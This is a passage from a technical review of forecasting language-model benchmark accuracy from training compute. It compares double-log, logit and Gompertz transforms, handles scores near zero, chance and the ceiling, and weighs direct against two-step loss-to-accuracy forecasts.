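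The double-log steps are equal because the transform reverses the calculation that produced the accuracies. The first logarithm recovers the total loss, which is five times the loss per token. The second turns each halving of the loss into a drop of ln 2, or about 0.69, and the outer minus sign turns that drop into a rise.

To see why the logit steps shrink, write *x* for the total loss on the answer. Then

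logit = −*x* − ln(1 − e^(−*x*)).

When *x* is large, the second term is almost zero and the logit is close to −*x*. The first tenfold increase in compute cuts *x* from 5 to 2.5, so it raises the logit by roughly 2.5. When *x* is small, the logit is close to −ln *x*, and each halving of *x* adds about 0.69. The increases in the logit therefore start large and shrink towards 0.69.

These differences would mislead a forecaster who had only the two smallest models. A straight line through their raw accuracies predicts 16% for the third model, and one through their logits predicts 54%. The actual figure is 29%, so a forecaster using raw accuracy would be surprised by an apparent jump, and one using logits would think that progress had stalled.

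The error can also go the other way. Suppose accuracy truly follows a straight line in logits and rises from −4 to 4 in steps of 2. The double-log steps are then 0.64, 1.12, 1.70 and 1.95, which looks like acceleration. Taking the logit therefore replaces the assumption that raw accuracy should rise in a straight line with the assumption that the log odds should, so it is not a neutral cure for apparent jumps. If answers depend on independent tokens, the assumption about log odds is wrong too. Even the correct link function guarantees only a straight line, not that equal steps along it are equal amounts of ability.

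### Longer answers and the Gompertz curve

For an answer of *L* tokens, the double-log value is

−ln(*L* × loss) = −ln *L* − ln(loss).

Answer length appears only in the first term, so it moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Going from 5 tokens to 20 lowers every value by ln 4, or 1.39, which is exactly two steps in the series. The 20-token task therefore has accuracies of about 0.000000002, 0.00005, 0.007, 0.082, 0.287 and 0.535. The last four are the same as the first four accuracies of the 5-token task, but require 100 times the compute.

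So in this model, longer answers delay the rise without making it steeper on a logarithmic compute axis. They can still make it look more sudden, because length affects how much of the curve we see. If a model guesses digits at random, its accuracy on a one-digit answer is 10%, so the curve has no long stretch near zero. On a 20-digit answer, accuracy starts at 10^(−20) and stays near zero through many increases in compute.

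The Gumbel distribution also helps explain the shift. Suppose each token has its own threshold and an answer is correct only once the model has passed all of them. The answer's threshold is then the highest of its tokens' thresholds. The highest of several independent draws from a Gumbel distribution also follows a Gumbel distribution, with the same shape but shifted to the right. Normal and logistic distributions don't have this property, so longer answers would change the shape of their curves as well as the position.

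The accuracy curve in the series also has a name. Let *C* be compute and suppose that loss per token falls as a power law, *A*/*C*^*b*, where *A* and *b* are positive constants. (In the series, *b* is about 0.30.) Then

accuracy = exp(−*LA*/*C*^*b*) = exp(−*LA* e^(−*b* ln *C*)).

As a function of ln *C*, this is an exponential inside another exponential, which makes it a Gompertz curve. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz introduced the curve in 1825 to describe human mortality. Fogelson and colleagues derive it from independent tokens in the same way, and propose it as an explanation of why benchmark scores follow S-curves when plotted against log compute.

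A logistic curve comes from a different assumption, that the odds of success follow a power law in compute:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*C*/*C*mid)^*k*,

where *C*mid is the compute at which accuracy reaches 50% and *k* sets the steepness. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the logit rises in a straight line. The curve is symmetrical and steepest at 50%. A Gompertz curve is steepest at 1/e, or about 37%, and it approaches 100% much more gradually than it leaves zero.

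The two curves behave alike at high accuracy, where the error rate falls roughly as a power law in both, but they differ greatly at low accuracy. A logistic curve drawn through the third and fourth models in the series predicts 90% accuracy for the largest model, which scored 86%. For the smallest model it predicts 4.7%, about seven times the true 0.7%. The choice of curve therefore matters most for small models, and claims of emergence depend on how those models perform.

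Fogelson and colleagues don't distinguish between the logistic and Gompertz curves. Their argument produces a Gompertz curve, but they support it by citing two 2024 papers that fitted logistic curves to benchmark scores. Both curves are S-shaped, so the argument accounts for the general pattern, but it doesn't explain why a logistic curve in particular should fit.

They also use the formula to estimate how much compute it takes to make a model more reliable. When errors are rare, the error rate is close to the total loss, so halving the error rate requires halving the loss. With the exponent from the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, this takes roughly 90 times as much compute. The approximation fails for weaker models. In the series, the last halving of the loss reduces the error rate from 27% to 14%, nearly half, but the first reduces it only from 99% to 92%. The Chinchilla exponent also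 describes loss on general text, which can fall much more slowly than loss on a particular task.

### Which curve fits real benchmarks

The best evidence for the double-log transform comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025). In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and scored them on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. After correcting for guessing on multiple-choice tasks, they found that −ln(accuracy) fell as a power law in compute when the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed fixed, which is a straight line on the double-log scale when plotted against log compute.

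They fitted the line to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest average error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also fitted a broken power law, which has more adjustable constants, and its predictions were off by 2.5 points on average. Each formula did better on six of the benchmarks.

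These are good predictions, but they don't show that double-log is better than logit, because the comparison didn't include a logistic curve. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance, because those results were too noisy. That is sensible for predicting the accuracy of large models, but it removes the part of the range where the two curves differ most.

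The fit also doesn't confirm the independent-token model. Half of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, on which a model doesn't have to produce a string of correct tokens. The average errors on the three exact-match tasks were 1.7, 2.6 and 5.6 points, while the errors on the six multiple-choice tests ranged from 0.5 to 3.0. If independent tokens were the reason for the straight line, we'd expect the exact-match predictions to be the best. Krajewski and colleagues present their formula as empirical and point out that a benchmark's curve depends on its mix of questions.

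Mixing different kinds of questions can produce a curved double-log plot even when the plot for each kind is straight. Suppose half the questions in the series need 5 tokens and half need 80. Each half gives a straight line with steps of 0.69, but the steps for overall accuracy are 0.58, 0.50, 0.39, 0.28 and 0.27. An analyst who saw only the overall accuracy would conclude that progress was slowing.

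The mix of questions can also create a straight line that no single question would produce. Krajewski and colleagues gave models several attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. If all problems were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the share left unsolved would shrink exponentially with the number of attempts. Instead, −ln(share solved) fell approximately as a power law. Fogelson and colleagues mention one explanation, that some problems are much harder than others and take far more attempts.

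Research on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers, has favoured the logistic curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured how often models solved 1,000 mathematics problems held back from training. They fitted a logistic curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and the results up to 100,000 hours followed it closely. They chose this curve over a power law because its fits were more stable. They don't report comparing it with a Gompertz curve, and their fits, too, usually leave out the early part of the curve, roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours.

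Their curve also has an adjustable ceiling, which was 61% for their best method. The logit of raw accuracy would flatten as the model approached that ceiling, so the line is straight only after rescaling accuracy so that the model's starting accuracy is 0 and the ceiling is 1. Estimating a ceiling from early data is risky. Cramer describes how Pierre-François Verhulst, who invented the logistic function, fitted it to Belgium's population in 1815, 1830 and 1845 and estimated a limit of 6.6 million, but the population had reached 10.2 million by 2003.

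Different curves may fit the data about equally well over a limited range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits reinforcement-learning results with both a logistic curve in log compute and a straight line in raw score against log compute. Both fit the observed range well but give very different predictions beyond it, where the straight line eventually goes above 100%.

Researchers can sometimes test a link function against data without extrapolating, instead of adopting the logit by default. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) studies scores between −1 and 1 from a method that needs no answer key. If a link function is right for these scores, each transformed score should be the sum of one number for the model and one for the item. The raw scores came close to this pattern, while logit and probit transforms produced violations two to seven times as large. These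 scores are averages of a different kind from accuracy, so the result doesn't count against using logits for ordinary benchmarks.

The choice of transform matters much less for ranking models. On a single benchmark, a monotone transform can't change their order. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) estimates a model's ability across many questions from both its accuracy and the length of its written reasoning. According to the paper, a wrong link function typically changes the estimates by an unknown constant and should preserve their order. In simulations with the wrong link, the method still ranked models more accurately than a standard logistic model with the right one, because it also used the length of the reasoning.

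## Scores near zero, near chance and near the maximum

A model that gets every question wrong has odds of zero, so its logit, the logarithm of the odds, is minus infinity. A perfect score has a logit of plus infinity, and neither value can go on a chart. The probit and double-log scales also run to infinity at both ends, and the log error rate does at the top. Small models often score zero or close to chance, and the best models often differ only near the maximum. Analysts have to adjust such scores before transforming them, and the adjustment can move a point further than a real difference between models would.

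### Plotting a score of zero

The usual correction adds half a correct answer and half a wrong answer to the counts. For *s* correct answers out of *n*, it gives

corrected logit = ln((*s* + 0.5) / (*n* − *s* + 0.5)).

Some analysts add one correct and one incorrect answer instead. Others replace a score of zero with an arbitrary small number, such as one in a million. The results for a test of 100 questions are as follows.

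| Correct answers | No correction | Add 0.5 | Add 1 | Limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −5.30 | −4.62 | −13.82 |
| 2 | −3.89 | −3.67 | −3.50 | −3.89 |
| 20 | −1.39 | −1.37 | −1.35 | −1.39 |

The choice of correction hardly matters at 20 correct answers. But the gap between a model with no correct answers and a model with two is 1.6 logits under the first correction, 1.1 under the second and 9.9 under the third, so the same two results could look like gradual or abrupt improvement.

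The logit of a zero score also depends on the length of the test. With the half-answer correction, a score of 0 out of 1,000 has a logit of −7.60, against −5.30 for 0 out of 100. Two models that got every question wrong would therefore appear 2.3 logits apart if one were tested on 1,000 questions and the other on 100.

A success rate far below 1/*n* usually produces a score of zero on *n* questions, and no correction can recover the true rate. A score of zero implies, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 questions, or −3.5 logits, but it sets no lower limit. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the safety of AI agents, describes such one-sided bounds as classical and notes that demonstrating a very small failure rate takes very many trials.

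More questions lower the limit, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with GPT-3's arithmetic, but few benchmarks can produce new questions as cheaply as sums.

### Two early forecasts from low success rates

One response to zeros is to leave them out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, which OpenAI registered before training finished. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and the formula

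−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α*C*^(−*k*),

where *C* is compute and α and *k* are positive constants. Averaging the logarithms gives hard problems great weight. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45%, but the average logarithm is the same as if it passed both 3% of the time. A single pass rate of zero would make the average infinite.

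OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of samples. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one in the published chart. It was almost as accurate for the other groups, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Berti and colleagues point out that OpenAI didn't fully disclose its method.

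The extrapolation was impressive, but the filter removed the problems on which small models scored zero, so the forecast can't show that a rise from zero is predictable. OpenAI only hypothesised that the formula held for every problem, and wrote that very low pass rates are "difficult or impossible to estimate".

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate success rates near zero in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until *r* of them pass. If this takes *K* samples, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. They set *r* to 1 or 2 and limited sampling to about 100,000 answers per question, so the method can detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000.

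*r*/*K* is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the pass rate, but it is too high on average. If the true rate is one in a thousand and *r* is 1, a few lucky early passes raise the average estimate to about seven in a thousand. When *r* is 2, the average is about two in a thousand.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and predicted the largest model's results from the results of models with up to 1.5 billion. They assumed a straight line on the double-log scale. With one line for the whole of HumanEval, they predicted a pass rate of 6.55% for the largest model in the first series, and the actual rate was 5.990%. They then fitted each question separately, using the loss on the correct answer where there were too few passes, and predicted 5.987%, a relative error of 0.05%.

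That was the best of four results. With the same method, the prediction was off by 1.7% on a task about dates, by 2.9% on HumanEval for the second series, and by 19% on Emoji Movie, in which a model names a film from a string of emoji. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next, so this was a far shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's. More importantly, models that would ordinarily have scored zero on Emoji Movie, often cited as an emergent ability, were improving steadily.

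Some curves remained irregular even with better resolution. On five of eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns in a prompt, progress sped up even on the double-log scale. On the other three, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 samples. Hu and colleagues also proved that a chain of steps, each improving at its own steady rate, would make progress slow down on this scale, because the slowest step eventually limits overall progress. So the need for several steps can't explain the acceleration. They suggest that larger models switch to a better internal mechanism. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data better, but it also had more adjustable constants, and they call their check of the idea superficial.

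### Later ways to get off the floor

The models in both forecasts are long out of date, but zeros remain a problem on harder benchmarks. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, extended OpenAI's formula to pass-at-*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a success rate *p* on a single attempt, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a rate of one in a thousand becomes 63% with 1,000 attempts. They tested the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems.

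For single attempts on GSM8K, their fitted formula contains a constant of about 2 that does not shrink with more compute. Taken literally, this caps accuracy at e^(−2), or about 14%. GPT-4 had already scored 92%, although OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in its training data. The cap probably reflects the difficulty of fitting a curve to scores near zero, and it disappeared when the models had about 100 attempts at each problem. Even then, forecasts for the largest model were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of its compute.

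Repeated sampling still leaves some problems with no successes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, avoid assigning those problems a success rate of zero by assuming that success rates across problems follow a flexible curve called a beta distribution. They fit this curve directly to the counts of successes and attempts, so ten failures in ten attempts count as weaker evidence of difficulty than 1,000 failures in 1,000. They also take more samples on the hardest problems. Their predictions were much closer to the results from 10,000 samples per problem than those of earlier methods.

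A different approach is to make the test problems easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each token, and varied the amount of help. Small models that scored near zero without help then had measurable scores, which rose smoothly with both help and compute. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, they forecast the unaided GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOPs. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while a standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low.

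Compared with the GPT-4 forecast, this is stronger evidence that a rise from near zero can be predictable, because it covers a thousandfold increase in compute and includes the models that scored near zero. However, the method needs worked solutions, and the best version also needs a stronger model. A developer working at the limit of what any model can do may have neither.

Estimating rates far below one in 100,000 requires another technique, which researchers have developed mainly for rare harmful outputs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's parameters so that it produces the rare output more often, then weight each sample by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. They tested this on events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events on a small model, 128 samples gave estimates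 that were usually within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth. That is very good for so few samples, but it is still an error of up to 2.8 in either direction on a logit axis.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that when researchers grade such estimates, error measures based on logarithms are also undefined if an estimate is exactly zero. They solve this by adding a small constant inside the formula, much like adding half an answer.

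### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score expected from guessing, and PassUntil doesn't help, because a model that guesses among four options soon passes. The standard correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a share *q* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is then *p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*c*, which rearranges to

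*q* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

With four options, *c* is 0.25. The share of questions that the model answers correctly without guessing, *q*, is 1.3% at an accuracy of 26% and 6.7% at 30%. Going from 26% to 30% adds 1.67 to the logit of *q* but only 0.20 to the logit of raw accuracy, which makes a real improvement near chance look negligible.

With the corrected logit, noise can look like a large improvement. On a test of 1,000 questions, the 95% interval around a score of 26% runs from about 23% to 29%. This range includes the chance score of 25%, so the interval for the corrected logit has no lower limit. A model that scores 24% has a negative *q* and therefore no corrected logit. Dropping such models from the chart creates a bias, because models that guess and get lucky stay in. A cut-off well above chance, like the one Krajewski and colleagues used, reduces this bias.

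The assumption about guessing is also crude. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess correctly half the time, and the formula will count a third of the answers as known. A model that tends to choose a plausible wrong option will score below chance. If a model doesn't answer in the required format, its floor may be closer to zero than to 25%.

### Ceilings below 100%

If the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists human errors in labelling the correct answers among the reasons that benchmark scores misrepresent what models can do. With a floor *c* and a ceiling *d*, the logit becomes

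ln((*p* − *c*) / (*d* − *p*)).

If the floor is zero and a model improves from 92.5% to 95%, the gain is 0.43 logits with a ceiling of 100% and 0.84 logits with a ceiling of 97%. The gain is about twice as large with the lower ceiling because the model has eliminated more than half of its avoidable errors.

The ceiling has to be estimated, and a small audit gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers check 200 randomly chosen questions and find six wrong answers, the 95% interval for the error rate is 1.4% to 6.4%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 93.6% to 98.6%. The improvement is 0.55 logits if the ceiling is 98.6%, but if the ceiling is 93.6%, the second score is above it and its logit is undefined.

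In practice, a model can score above the ceiling because it may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or may have memorised the key from its training data. Fitting the ceiling as an adjustable constant avoids the need for an audit, but *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes S-curves of this kind as sensitive to the starting values of the fit.

Even with a perfect key, conclusions about high scores can depend on the scale. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each command-line task, to separate the tasks that a model can't do from those it does unreliably. With one attempt, the large model GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% and the smaller Tmax-9B solved 55.1%. When a task counted as solved if any of the 32 attempts worked, the figures were 92.0% and 84.0%. The paper concludes that repeated sampling narrows the gap, which fell from 17.7 percentage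 points to 8.0, but in logits the gap was 0.78 both times.

### What a logit plot must report

A reader can't interpret a chart in logits without knowing the floor and the ceiling, where they came from, and what the analyst did with scores at or beyond them. If the ceiling is uncertain, the chart should show the result for more than one ceiling.

The sample size should include both the number of questions and the number of attempts at each. In *PotARCin* (2026), a study of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. The totals were similar even though the model solved many puzzles in only one of the runs. More attempts at the same puzzles would measure that variation better, but would show little about how the model would do on new ones.

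Error bars matter more in logits than in raw accuracy. On 100 questions, the standard error of raw accuracy is 5 percentage points at a score of 50% and only 1.4 at a score of 2%. In logits, it is about 0.2 at 50% and 0.7 at 2%, so low scores that look precise on an accuracy chart are the least precise on a logit chart. The simplest textbook interval has zero width when a model gets nothing right. The Wilson interval, which *PotARCin* uses, runs from 0 to 3.7% for a score of 0 out of 100. When an analyst converts this interval to logits, the lower end becomes minus infinity, which can be drawn as an arrow pointing off the chart. Publishing the raw counts as well lets readers redo the conversion with a different floor or ceiling.

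## From log-likelihood to accuracy, and whether jumps can be forecast

If log-likelihood improves smoothly while accuracy jumps, a forecaster should be able to extend the smooth curve to a larger model and convert the result into accuracy. In 2023, Wei called this an open question. Researchers have since made fairly accurate forecasts for benchmarks on which small models already beat chance. Forecasting when models will first beat chance has proved harder. One reason, on multiple-choice tests, is that the log-likelihood of the correct answer doesn't show how much probability the model gives each wrong answer.

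### From a probability to a right or wrong answer

Schaeffer, the lead author of the mirage paper, worked with Schoelkopf and others on *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which examines how a model's probabilities are converted into multiple-choice accuracy. The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct answer over the model's whole vocabulary. Exponentiating this gives a probability. The software then divides that probability by the total for all the listed options to get the correct answer's share. The model gets the question right if the correct answer has the largest share.

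Here are invented numbers for one question with four options and a model in three sizes:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | −4.61 | −3.91 | −1.61 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.080 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
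| Correct answer's share of the listed options | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correct answer becomes more probable with each increase in model size. From the small model to the medium one, its probability doubles, but the probability of the strongest wrong option rises more than sevenfold. The medium model therefore gets the question wrong, although the log-probability of the correct answer, taken alone, would show steady progress.

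Wrong options can gain probability because learning the topic of a question makes every plausible answer more likely. For example, a model may learn that a question asks for a metal, and raise the probabilities of copper, zinc and tin, before it learns that the answer is tin. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rose together, as Wei and colleagues had found with LaMDA. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude.

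Accuracy on the question depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct answer and the most likely wrong answer. In the table, the gap is 0.92 for the small model, −0.41 for the medium one and 0.92 for the large one. Even if both log-probabilities follow smooth trends, a forecaster has to predict the difference between them. Suppose the forecasts are −2.0 for the correct answer and −2.1 for the wrong one, and each could be off by 0.2. These are good forecasts of log-probability, but they don't determine which answer will have the higher one.

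On a question with four options, the model is always right if the correct option has more than 0.5 of the probability, and always wrong if it has less than 0.25, because some other option then has a larger share. Between those values, the result depends on how the rest of the probability is distributed. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a correct option with a probability of 0.4. If the other three options split the remaining 0.6 evenly, the model is right, but if one of them has more than 0.4, the model is wrong.

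Written answers also depend on a comparison of probabilities when the software always picks the most probable token, as with models B and C earlier, but the correct token is then compared with every other token in the vocabulary, not just a few listed options.

### The weakening link with compute

To measure how much these steps matter, Schaeffer and colleagues scored models of up to 13 billion parameters from five families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. A rank correlation of 1 means more compute always came with a better score.

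On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by log-probability. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities doesn't change rank correlations, because the models stay in the same order. Dividing by the total for the listed options then reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little or no difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Across combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, the full ordering from log-probability down to accuracy held at least 82% of the time.

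The fall from 90% to 40% happens while the score is still continuous. This complicates the mirage paper's use of the Brier score to remove jumps, because the Brier score also depends on the wrong options. In the table above, it gets much worse before it gets better. A continuous metric can therefore remove a jump from a chart without making the next model's score easy to predict.

The further fall at the last step is harder to interpret, because a right-or-wrong score can't correlate perfectly with compute. Suppose all the weaker models get a question wrong and all the stronger ones get it right, which is the most orderly pattern possible. With many models, the score's rank correlation with compute is √(3*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of models that get the question right. This is above 0.75 only if *q* is between 25% and 75%, and it is just 0.52 if a tenth of the models get the question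 right. So some of the low correlations for accuracy come from the statistic and not from unpredictable models.

It also matters whether the forecast is for one question or a whole benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fluctuations in the probabilities of wrong options don't average out, because the average is little help in predicting which questions the model will get wrong. This is true, but benchmark accuracy depends only on how many questions the model gets right. If 30 questions out of 1,000 switch from right to wrong and 35 switch the other way, accuracy rises by half a percentage point.

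Krajewski and colleagues found a much tighter relationship at the level of whole benchmarks. They fitted logistic curves that converted average log-probability, loss or Brier score into accuracy, and the curves explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy across their models. A forecaster may therefore be able to predict a benchmark score without being able to predict the individual answers. (Explaining 95% of the variation across models that range from very weak to strong still leaves room for errors of several points.)

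For single questions, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option. They don't test how well those trends would extrapolate, and extrapolating them would probably be difficult because the probabilities are widely spread.

### Predicting loss first and accuracy second

The usual forecasting method has two steps. In the notation of Truong and colleagues,

loss = α*C*^(−β) + γ

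accuracy = *a* × σ(*b*(loss − *l*₀)) + *c*

where *C* is training compute, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, and the forecaster fits the remaining constants to small models. The loss here is task loss, the cross-entropy on the benchmark's own correct answers. The constant *b* is negative, so accuracy rises as loss falls. The floor is *c*, the ceiling is *a* + *c*, and accuracy is halfway between them when the loss equals *l*₀.

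In this method, compute appears only in the first formula, where a power law usually works, and any sudden rise in accuracy has to come from the second. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models. It predicted the log-likelihood of the correct choice from training compute, then used an S-curve to predict accuracy from that log-likelihood.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) fitted both steps to a series of small models and predicted the accuracy of two much larger ones. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. The average errors were 3.8 and 4.2 percentage points, respectively. On four benchmarks, including MMLU, the predictions were within 2 points. On the two ARC benchmarks, the first step predicted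 too high a loss, so the second step predicted too low an accuracy.

An error in the first step matters most where accuracy is rising fastest, so the method is least reliable where people most want a forecast. Suppose accuracy runs from 25% to 95%, *l*₀ is 0.9 and *b* is −8. At a loss of 0.9, accuracy is 60%, but forecasting the loss as 0.93 would lower the predicted accuracy to 56%. At a loss of 1.3, where accuracy is still close to chance, the same error of 0.03 changes the prediction by less than one percentage point.

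Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy from model size and training data without first predicting loss. The average error was more than 30 points for both models.

### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Their direct formula, −ln(accuracy) = *A*/*C*^α, gives the straight line on the double-log scale described earlier. They fitted this formula, the broken power law and two versions of the two-step method to smaller training runs, then used each to predict the results of larger ones.

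| Method | Average error on larger runs (percentage points) | *R*² on the fitted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Direct, broken power law | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two steps, S-curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 0.974 |

*R*² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the formula explains, averaged over benchmarks. (The paper's benchmark-by-benchmark results give the power law an average error of 2.0 points, the figure quoted earlier.)

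Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger errors to the second step amplifying mistakes made in the first. As evidence, they say the two-step formulas often fitted the smaller runs better than the direct ones but still extrapolated worse. Their averages don't support this, because both two-step formulas have a lower *R*² than both direct ones. The two-step formulas may have extrapolated worse simply because they fitted worse.

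Krajewski and colleagues probably disagree with Bhagia and colleagues less than it appears, because the two groups worked on different problems. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters at 20 in this test, and their largest run used about 4 × 10^22 FLOPs. The 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier test had about 570 training tokens per parameter and used roughly 1.7 × 10^23 FLOPs. A one-step formula for that model has to account for the effects of both compute and training a small model for a very long time.

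Direct formulas can account for this to some extent. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted

−ln(accuracy) = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The average error was 1.8 points on runs that they had held back, which included models with 160 tokens per parameter. That is well short of 570, but it shows that forecasts can skip loss without being off by 30 points.

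Neither version is designed to forecast a rise from chance. Krajewski and colleagues report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which depends on the task and the training data. When they trained models on C4, a collection of web text, accuracy on general questions still followed the formula, but accuracy on mathematics and code stayed close to chance. A forecast for one training mixture may therefore be useless for another.

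### Tasks that don't follow the curve

The results so far come from benchmarks that researchers chose for forecasting, and other tasks behave less regularly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. They looked for tasks on which performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of loss, such as

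score = *a* × e^(*c* × loss) + *b*.

Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, came close to such a line. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The 61% is the share of tasks whose results didn't lie near a line. It isn't a rate of failed forecasts, because the test didn't check whether a formula could predict a model it hadn't seen. A task with a sharp rise counts as irregular even if it follows a smooth S-curve, although Lourie and colleagues point out that such a curve is hard to extrapolate. Gadre and colleagues had themselves concluded that single tasks could be hard to predict, and that averages over dozens of tasks gave clearer trends.

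More worryingly, a trend could change when researchers changed the experiment slightly. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies' results on ten shared tasks, plotting both against loss on the same text. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance in one study changed direction as loss fell, while in the other it followed a clean curve. The studies differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend simply because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

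The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both cases, and only the loss values on the horizontal axis had changed.

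One explanation is that an average loss discards too much information. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* by giving logistic curves the true future loss rather than a forecast, an unrealistic advantage. The curves' accuracy predictions were still off by an average of 3.56 points across 66 tasks. On MMLU, the error was 3.6 points, hardly better than the 3.9 points from always guessing the average accuracy of the training runs.

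As an alternative, they trained a small neural network on thousands of accuracy curves from other models. Given the first 20% of a training run, along with the losses on individual tokens, it predicted accuracy in the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 points. A version given only past accuracy beat the logistic curves on nine of ten well-known benchmarks, even though the curves were given the model's true future average loss.

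However, predicting the rest of a training run is easier than predicting a larger model, and many of these runs were of small models whose accuracy didn't change much. An average error of 2 points is less impressive on a benchmark where scores differ by only a few points.

### Making the task easier for small models

When every available model scores at chance, past accuracy is no help. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, made this case their starting point. They plotted accuracy against pretraining loss and described it with two straight segments:

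accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*.

Accuracy stays at *B* until the loss falls below *E*, then rises with slope *A*. The aim was to predict *E* using only models whose loss was still above *E*.

They did this by fine-tuning the weak models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models started to beat chance at a higher loss than models that had only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moved the starting point further towards weak models. Snell and colleagues modelled this shift as

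*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + constant,

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples. They fitted the formula to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, then reduced *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a prediction of when models will succeed without fine-tuning.

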